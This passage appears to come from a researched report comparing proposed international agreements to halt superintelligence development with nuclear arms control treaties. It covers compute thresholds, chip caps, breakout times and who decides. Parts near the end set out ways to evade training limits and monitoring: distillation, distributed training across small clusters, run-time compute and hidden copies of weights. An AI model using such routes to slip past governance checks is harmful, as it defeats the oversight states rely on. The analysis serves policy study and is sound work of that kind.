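Leaving the treaty did not improve Japan's position for long. In July 1940 Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the American fleet, which Japanese shipyards could not match. Katō had been right that Japan could not win a building race with the United States. Japan would probably have been better off staying in the treaty, but the officers in charge when it left thought they could win the race.

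## What do draft AI agreements ask of each side?

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement sets the same limits for every state, unlike the Washington Naval Treaty, which gave Japan a lower limit than Britain and the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains all fifteen articles of the draft, with a commentary on each. This MIRI draft, whose training ban came up earlier, aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

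Other designs divide the burden differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same limits but gives every party a vote. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, while leaving powerful states to deter one another.

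*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal, combined its cap with promises to share the benefits of safe AI and to negotiate in good faith to prevent an arms race. The promise to negotiate echoes Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a discouraging model. MIRI's draft has no such clause because the agreement itself would stop the race on the day it took effect.

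None of these designs comes from a government.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Conjecture and ControlAI | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is limited | Every party | Every party | Members directly, superpowers through pressure | Rogue states and non-state groups |
| Main rule | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitored chips; restricted research | The same | Limits like MIRI's, backed by trade penalties | No large supply of advanced chips |
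| What followers receive | A halt by the leaders; monitored chips | The same, plus votes | Trade with members; help against retaliation | Less risk from terrorists |
| Who decides | The United States and China | A conference of all parties and a 15-seat council | The coalition, with penalties set in advance | Mainly the states that supply chips |
| Outsiders | No AI chips; force as a last resort | The same | Penalties rising to economic isolation | Depends on whether suppliers trust them |

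### The same limits for every party

MIRI's draft requires every party to prevent training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in its jurisdiction. It has no counterpart to the NPT article that separates states with nuclear weapons from those without. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand and wait for approval, while smaller runs need no permission. Developers may keep their existing models but cannot train them much further.

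Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Governments have 120 days to find and register these groups. Private owners such as Microsoft and Alibaba keep their chips and can go on running existing AI services, but they can't develop successors to those services.

The draft also restricts research, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The restrictions cover more powerful ways of training general-purpose AI and the design of more efficient AI chips. A technical body decides which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. If it bans a topic, parties may not fund, teach or publish work on it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains unrestricted.

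For the United States, this is a much larger concession than anything in the NPT. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". One reason they give why Washington might sign anyway is that it can't get the same result alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The leaders therefore need the followers' restraint, which gives the followers bargaining power.

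The other reason for leaders to accept restraint is fear. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, with a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with its makers'), which would kill its owner too. On that view, the leaders have no advantage to give up, and they would want restraint for their own protection even if followers offered nothing in return.

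But a president who thinks American companies can control superintelligence would see the same draft as giving away an enormous lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The draft is written for leaders who already want limits, so it doesn't show whether leaders would accept them in exchange for non-proliferation.

Followers might also object to the order of events. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path in which the United States and China start with declarations, then exchange information, and negotiate limits on training only in the third stage. But Scher and colleagues also recommend that governments act today to keep advanced chip development and supply chains in a small group of countries. A follower hoping to build its own chip industry would therefore have to hold back well before any leader stopped training.

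They also expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. Splitting it up would be convenient for negotiators but risky for followers. Countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons did so permanently, while the limits on American and Russian warheads were in a separate treaty that has now expired. A follower that wanted the leaders' limits to last would do better to insist on a single text.

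A newer plan would require less of the leaders. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that recommends a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would keep scaling up, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A slowdown is easier for a leader to accept than a halt, but a follower that had agreed to hold back would still face someone else's superintelligence, only later.

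### Washington and Beijing decide

MIRI's draft sets equal limits but gives the United States and China more power to apply and change them. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The council appoints the head of the technical body, sets policy and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Both governments must consent to these decisions, and either can veto the technical body's actions.

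Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the banned amount. It has to report all its training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, so the company must expect both to find out how it trains its models. An American company would need the same two approvals, but one would come from its own government.

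France would have no such power over American or Chinese runs. It could request an inspection of an American site, but the United States could block it.

The draft also lets the technical body exempt activities from the ban, including self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's head considers safe. Only council members can veto an exemption, and they can amend the agreement by themselves. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt their suggestions.

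These arrangements don't follow from the limits, since the If Anyone Builds It draft attaches very different ones to nearly identical rules.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector must both agree | An international agency; silence for 30 days counts as approval |
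| Ordering a short-notice inspection | Every council member must agree | A majority of the council |
| Exempting a run from the ban | The technical body, unless a council member objects | Two-thirds of the council |
| Information about declared runs | Goes to Washington and Beijing | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Paying the budget | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on UN dues |

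Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that AI changes fast and two governments can revise a threshold more quickly than a hundred. They add that no agreement would work without both governments, and that neither would trust anyone else to check on the other. They also say the council emulates the NPT's Board of Governors, but the NPT has no such board. They presumably mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 35 members, most without nuclear weapons.

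### Would equal limits satisfy followers?

China would gain a lot from this draft. It would have the same limits and the same veto as the United States. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties, which would largely undo the export controls that Chinese diplomats complained about in 2024. The United States would keep some control because it could veto individual approvals. Sales of chipmaking equipment would also need the whole council's consent, so the United States could keep blocking the Dutch machines China most wants. China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States in exchange for the United States no longer moving ahead.

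France or Japan would get a real limit on the two council members, the United States and China, something the NPT never gave its non-nuclear members. But they would have no control over how long the limit lasted. Their main protection would be that both council members must agree to lift the ban. That is fairly good protection while the two distrust each other, but it would fail if they agreed that the danger had passed.

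The draft expects the two leaders to end the halt on AI development eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, such as a record over several years of solving alignment problems and a development project under global monitoring, but the draft's articles contain no such conditions. The two leaders could agree to restart development on terms that suited them, and everyone else would learn the terms afterwards. A middle power would probably want a vote on the restart more than on any other decision in the text.

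The NPT has the opposite imbalance. It puts no numerical limit on the leaders, and the followers can't make them carry out their side of the bargain. But the followers can stop the leaders from rewriting it, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and binds only the states that ratify it. MIRI's draft would make the leaders stop at once, but they could later rewrite the rules, because an amendment takes effect for everyone once the council agrees.

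Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI might also join the council, but they leave its membership to negotiation. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML, as does South Korea, whose companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But in its 2026 summary, MIRI wrote that the council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the two superpowers.

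As long as each member has a veto, adding members to the council would make the ban harder to lift, which followers would like, but also harder to tighten if new training methods made smaller runs dangerous. The head of the technical body can change a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Majority voting avoids that problem but creates a worse one for the leading AI powers. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, eight of the fifteen council members could order an inspection of an American data centre over US objections. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose the veto they have at the UN, and the ten elected members could outvote them. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to agree to that.

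One possible compromise, which is in neither draft, would let the council raise the training limit only with the approval of a majority of all parties, and leave all other decisions to the council. The followers would then have a say in the decision that matters most to them, and the leaders could still respond quickly to new dangers.

This may matter little to a state with no AI industry, since it gives up nothing it was likely to build and the council members cover the costs. States that could develop AI are more likely to object, because they would be handing control over a future industry to two competitors. Equal limits meet the central demand for reciprocity, which is a binding restraint on the leader. They don't meet the separate demand for a share in decisions, and a government might well refuse over that alone.

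### What staying out would cost

Under MIRI's draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. The technical body would normally refuse sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement.

Parties may not sell "advanced" chips to non-parties without the technical body's permission. The draft defines a chip as advanced if its manufacturing process is 28 nanometres or finer. Manufacturers reached that level around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in almost every current phone and laptop. A state that refused to join would need that body's approval to import ordinary electronics.

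Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power from data centres in member states, although Scher and colleagues say that parties could cut this off too. As a last resort, the draft allows parties to use force against a state that is building superintelligence, whether or not it has signed.

Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join, but whether it works as one depends on what access a state already has. A Chinese company would gain chips that it can't legally buy today. A Japanese company can already buy them, so the agreement would offer Japan continued access under new supervision, and threaten to take that access away if Japan stayed out. For Japan, this is closer to the sanctions that discouraged nuclear programmes than to the civilian technology that Article IV of the NPT promised. The draft contains no equivalent of that article's "inalienable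 right". It does not oblige anyone to share technology, and parties get access to models that others have trained only if the owner agrees.

The pressure to join would probably work on most countries. MIRI argues that the agreement could succeed without universal membership if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition that included the United States and China would control nearly all of these. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract almost every other state, "even if some are reluctant", and mention economic sanctions for those that hold out. Other countries might then sign even if they thought the terms unfair, and might comply grudgingly, as Brazil has done with nuclear inspections.

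### Could middle powers move first?

All of this depends on the United States and China wanting a halt. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explains why a middle power might not want to wait for that. A middle power has little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and can't make a superpower stop by itself. It could ally with one of the superpowers and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager".

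The middle power's wager succeeds only if its patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a devastating war with its rival. To use invented odds, if each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if its patron later ignored its sovereignty.

The argument is strongest if AI takes over most AI research, because the leader's advantage could then only grow. If progress levels off before then, the future is much harder to predict, and allying with a leader looks less reckless.

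Some allies have already made good bargains. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and a large role in building data centres. It considers the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But the Emirates had money and energy that American companies wanted, so their bargain doesn't show how allies would fare once the patron no longer needed anything from them, which is the risk they take in these agreements.

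Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and warns that the United States could end up producing as much as 99 percent of world output. It wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and similar democracies to help the United States beat China and to use its need for them as leverage. This would be compensatory reciprocity, with no limit on the leader. The middle powers would have to secure their share early, in a form the United States could not take back later.

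Conjecture and ControlAI propose a coalition that tries to stop the race instead. Members would accept a verification system such as the one in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. This excludes Article III, which puts the United States and China in charge. The coalition would also have to rewrite parts of the remaining articles, because Article IV requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

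Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country outside the coalition went ahead with dangerous research, it would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty. All members would act together, so that no single country faced all of any retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

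The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and Japan together would roughly meet the first condition, but they have only about 7 percent of the world's people. The European Union and India would come close to meeting both. A coalition of rich American allies could not reach the population threshold alone, and India has a long record of refusing agreements it considers unequal.

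Conjecture and ControlAI hope membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, until each superpower could badly damage the other by joining and the last one outside would face isolation. Both groups accept that timing is critical, because a government that believes superintelligence is close may put up with any economic cost to get it first.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that Washington would never let another country dictate its AI policy, because the subject is too polarised and resisting foreign pressure is too easy a political win at home. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with honesty about what their plan would require, which in his reading includes threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

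The United States could also draw members away one by one with separate offers or threats. The coalition is supposed to share the burden of retaliation, but the first member to leave would probably get the best terms. The proposal's first version did not address this. Its drafters have since suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but these would also make countries more reluctant to join.

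Penalties alone are unlikely to fix this weakness, because the coalition's most important members are also the most exposed to American pressure. The coalition's strongest leverage would come from withholding Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, but both countries depend on the United States for their defence. Washington could threaten South Korea over memory chips, as it once did over South Korea's nuclear programme.

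### Restraining leaders by threat and others by supply

*Superintelligence Strategy* asks the leading states for no promises. It relies on powerful states holding one another back with the threat of sabotage, a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps. China expects that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, so it will sabotage American projects to prevent this. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. In the hopeful version, both countries then increase their capabilities slowly and together while the threat remains.

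This is a kind of limit on the leaders, but only states capable of serious sabotage can impose it. China probably can, while Belgium can't and would have to hope that Chinese threats protected it too. The middle-power coalition would try to give smaller states some of the same power by having them threaten jointly.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose controlling the chip supply, mainly to keep large amounts of computing power from rogue states and non-state groups. They consider denying it to powerful states worth thinking about, but focus on the other groups because they argue that powerful states can deter each other, while terrorists can't be relied on to respond to threats. They expect rivals to cooperate because powerful states want other states to keep track of their own advanced chips, just as the United States benefits if Russia keeps track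 of its bomb material.

Supplier controls of this kind already exist for nuclear technology. Exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, and they can refuse a sale without asking the buyer to sign anything. If the buyer can't make the product itself, the controls work largely regardless of what it thinks of the leaders' conduct. They would restrict a country like China less, because it has its own chip industry.

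However, the suppliers have to consent, and several of them are followers. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to make their companies turn away customers while American developers carried on without limits. Both governments have done this since 2023 for some of the chipmaking equipment that China wants to buy, under American pressure and without any limit on American AI in return.

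## How does a compute threshold differ from a stockpile limit?

Nuclear arms control treaties have mostly limited what each side owns, such as missiles and the warheads on them. MIRI's ban on large training runs limits what a party may do with chips it keeps. This difference affects how much warning other parties would get if someone broke the agreement, and therefore how far a follower can rely on a leader's promise.

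### What nuclear limits count

Besides its cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The two governments counted each warhead loaded on a missile toward the warhead cap. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles. Warheads in storage did not count, and the United States had roughly two thousand of them. The ceilings on missiles and bombers limited how many stored warheads either side could quickly load.

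The IAEA counts nuclear material rather than weapons, in units called "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of a single significant quantity, within about a month if the material could go straight into a weapon. The unit does not limit how much a state may hold. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities, and breaks no rule because the agency monitors it.

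The 2015 Iran deal set ceilings on material and equipment. Iran could hold up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67 percent enrichment, and could enrich with 5,060 of the roughly 19,000 centrifuges it had installed. Weapons material is usually enriched to around 90 percent. The negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. With a small stock and few centrifuges, Iran would have to start almost from scratch and enrich slowly. Better centrifuges would have shortened the breakout time, so the deal also restricted research on them.

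Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, after the United States left the deal. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put the breakout time at about twelve days. These estimates exclude the further months Iran would need to turn the material into a working weapon.

### Limiting the size of a training run

A compute threshold caps the size of each training run but lets parties own as many chips, and carry out as many smaller runs, as they like. The closest nuclear precedent, which Scher and colleagues cite, is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. They could still conduct as many smaller tests and build as many warheads as they wanted. They argued for years about compliance, because seismologists could only estimate the size of a distant explosion,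 and the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990.

Seismometers can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A training run is harder to identify from outside because it shows up mainly as electricity use, and a data centre that only serves customers also uses a lot of electricity.

Anyone who knows two facts about an ordinary language model can estimate its training compute:

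training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model trains on. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the figure of 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues use. Under their draft, a new run of this size would be illegal because it would use about three times the permitted compute.

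A compute threshold needs counting rules too. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small part of them at a time. An inspector who counted all of them would put its training compute at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure. Chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. To stop developers from shrinking their totals by switching formats, Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

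The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also counts later adjustments to a finished model as training. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training for models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Because the limits apply to each run, inspectors would have to watch for developers that trained the same model in several permitted runs.

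### How much warning would each limit give?

The time a party would need for a forbidden run is the run's total FLOP divided by the number of operations its chips actually do each second. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run project might get half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows in one place outside a declared facility, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a hundred thousand would need less than six hours.

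| H100s available | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days |

The last column is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Using 8-bit numbers would halve all these times, which is why Scher and colleagues give two years for sixteen chips to reach the ban threshold and about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts.

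A compute threshold without chip controls gives very little warning of a violation, because a leader with large data centres could obey it for years and then break it in an afternoon. A follower that gave up its own advanced training solely in return for the leader's promise to obey the threshold would take a considerable risk.

But a model that crosses the threshold isn't necessarily dangerous. MIRI set the ban low on purpose, and a developer that passed it after six hours would have a smaller model than some that anyone can already download. If the danger started at the size of Grok 4, a hundred thousand H100s would need almost four months to get there, and other governments might have time to react. American officials could calculate Iran's breakout time, but nobody can calculate the equivalent for dangerous AI because nobody knows where the danger starts. The table also leaves out the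 time developers spend preparing data and restarting failed runs.

A cap on chips is the true counterpart of a stockpile limit because it directly lengthens breakout time. To get a year's warning, as in the Iran deal, before a party could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would have to limit it to about 63 H100s. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the limit would be about 32,000. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even under the looser cap it would have to give up about 98 percent of its chips, and the United States would have to give up a larger share.

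The United States and Russia could retire missiles without disrupting civilian life, but the chips that could train a forbidden model also run today's AI services. Scher and colleagues think that if the chips were destroyed and the factories closed, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They still prefer to leave the chips running and rely on inspectors and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time. A party may therefore hold millions of chips in declared facilities, much as Japan may hold tonnes of plutonium.

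The draft also contains an optional limit on production, which comes closer to a stockpile limit. The Executive Council may cap the number of AI chips made each year at a level that allows parties to replace old chips and expand a little, but not to build a reserve. AI chips typically last only a few years, while warheads last for decades, so a production cap would start to control the total stock fairly soon. The council would have to act early, though, because by Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia alone will produce more computing power in 2026 than the whole world had in May of that year.

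An agreement probably needs both a compute threshold and a chip cap. The threshold prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute. If an agreement only capped chips, a country with 32,000 of them could legally spend a year training a model the size of Grok 4. The cap slows down a country that violates the threshold, which gives others time to respond. Without it, the same training run could take days.

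### How a fixed threshold loses force

A 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive today as it was in 1974, but a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a better model each year because developers find better methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much less compute a new model needs to match an older one. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a model as good as one that would have needed 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute at the start. That is about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

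The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from 2024 research. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year.

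Part of the disagreement is about how to compare models that were evaluated on different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability shrinks severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

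The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to how long a threshold would stay useful.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Source | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches a 10²⁶ run from the start | Time until one H100 does the work of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
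| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, as a possibility | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 1.1 years | 8 months |

A chip cap becomes less effective in the same way, as the last column shows. Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips but not for better training methods. If a cap gives a year's warning at signing and methods improve threefold over the next year, it will then give only four months' warning.

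MIRI's high figures are relevant to non-proliferation because they measure how little compute a developer needs to match what someone else has already done, which is what a follower would be trying to do. They are probably too high as a forecast, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. Epoch AI also suggests that most of the gain might come from better data. If followers make some of that data with the leaders' newest models, a halt by the leaders would cut off the supply of better models.

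Some evidence also suggests that a cap on large runs would slow the efficiency research that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. It puts the total gain at about 3,360-fold, where Ho's 2024 paper implied 22,000-fold over ten years. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold. Most of the larger gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test.

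This is only partly encouraging for supporters of a threshold, because MIRI's limit is a hundred million times larger than a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and would leave researchers far more room to experiment. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Another such jump could leave governments very little time to change the limit.

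The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP over five years. That is less than half the size of the largest run the draft now allows without permission, and sixteen H100s could finish it in about six days. Russia and the United States could keep New START's limit at 1,550 warheads for the life of the treaty and it would still be meaningful, but parties to an AI agreement would have to keep accepting tighter restrictions just to preserve the original level of safety.

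MIRI's draft restricts AI research to slow this erosion, much as the Iran deal restricted work on better centrifuges. Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He rates the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

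### Other ways around the threshold

Developers can also raise a model's abilities without a large training run. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better with more computing power at run time. None of that computing counts towards a training threshold, so a government could obey the limit and still get better results by running a permitted model for longer. Barnett notes that if dangerous results took a lot of run-time computing, they might only be feasible in large data centres that inspectors were already watching. The inspectors would then have to check what the models were doing, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

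Another method is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a way to stay below a threshold. MIRI's draft would leave in use dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers could distill any of them.

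*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. MIRI's limit for further training of old models is 10²³ FLOP, which is 1 percent of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could therefore do a normal amount of fine-tuning on a fairly large existing model without exceeding the limit, but would need the inspectors' approval to use more than 10²² FLOP.

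Distributed training would weaken the link between the threshold and the limit on chips. A developer would split the work among many small groups of chips in different places instead of using one large data centre. A thousand groups of sixteen H100s would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices. If they could work together perfectly, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. In practice, the run would take longer because internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. But AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train with less communication.

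The draft already forbids this, because it treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but violations would be hard to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit below sixteen chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower limit would bring more small companies and universities under inspection, and a competent government might be able to disguise the traffic.

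The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that people can copy a trained model. Barnett puts the best open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Someone who stole a model's weights would therefore already have the part that is expensive to produce, while someone who stole a warhead design would still have to obtain plutonium or uranium.

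Copying also makes violations hard to undo. In December 2015 Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia to get under its new ceiling, and inspectors could measure what was left. A government that trained a forbidden model could delete it but couldn't prove that it had kept no copy. Training produces many copies on many chips, and Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem. This is a strong reason to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, and so to want a longer breakout time. Once the run finishes, governments would have to control every small cluster that could run the model.

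### Does AI suit counting and capping?

Critics have used many of these points to argue against all compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote in a 2024 paper that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and rapidly changing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model two months after her paper appeared supported her view that measuring training compute would miss important gains in capability.

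The range of proposed limits also suggests that nobody knows where to set the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some of these thresholds trigger oversight and others a ban, but that explains only part of the spread. Specialists have also disputed the IAEA's significant quantities, but by a factor of less than ten.

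Advocates of thresholds reply that a threshold need only be an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out the models that deserve closer examination. More compute tends to produce more capable models, though the relationship is loose. Compute is also easier to measure than the alternatives. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers have considered using the quality of training data or a model's expected abilities, but there is no standard way to measure data quality, and abilities are hard to predict before training. Most proposals also provide for regular revision. One proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number, and other researchers suggest a review as often as every couple of months.

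The filter argument works well for a domestic regulator deciding which companies to audit, but less well for a non-proliferation agreement, which has to prevent dangerous models, not just catch most of them. A filter that misses an efficient model trained just below the threshold would fail at its main purpose. Frequent revision would help, but a treaty body would have to agree on a lower number each time, and any member about to start a large training run would have a reason to delay the change.

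*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) raises the broader objection that "count-and-cap" verification is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapon. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and an inspector who counted the chips would see no change. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, with their editing, after a conversation with one of them, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

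The argument that inspectors can't tell a legal brief from a cyberattack is persuasive against limits on how people use AI. A training threshold doesn't require them to make that distinction, because it is meant to prevent a new model from existing at all. Numerical limits are also possible for dual-use technologies. The Iran deal capped enriched uranium and centrifuges, which have civilian uses, at quantities that would make a weapon slow to produce.

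Dodge and Hochberg also claim that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. They are right about weights and mostly right about talent. Their claim is weaker for computing power, because they want Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and a government can enforce that only if it can track who has them. Barnett disagrees with them and thinks the same concentrated supply chain makes it feasible to track new chips for an international agreement.

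Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that today's export controls leak. They cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 over AI servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks give China some chips that Washington meant to deny it, but American companies continue at full speed. Leaks would do more damage to a treaty, because the side that obeyed it would also have held back its own development. Even a short lapse in monitoring might be enough for a violation if the threshold is one that a large data centre could cross in six hours.

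## Does one compute limit burden leaders and followers equally?

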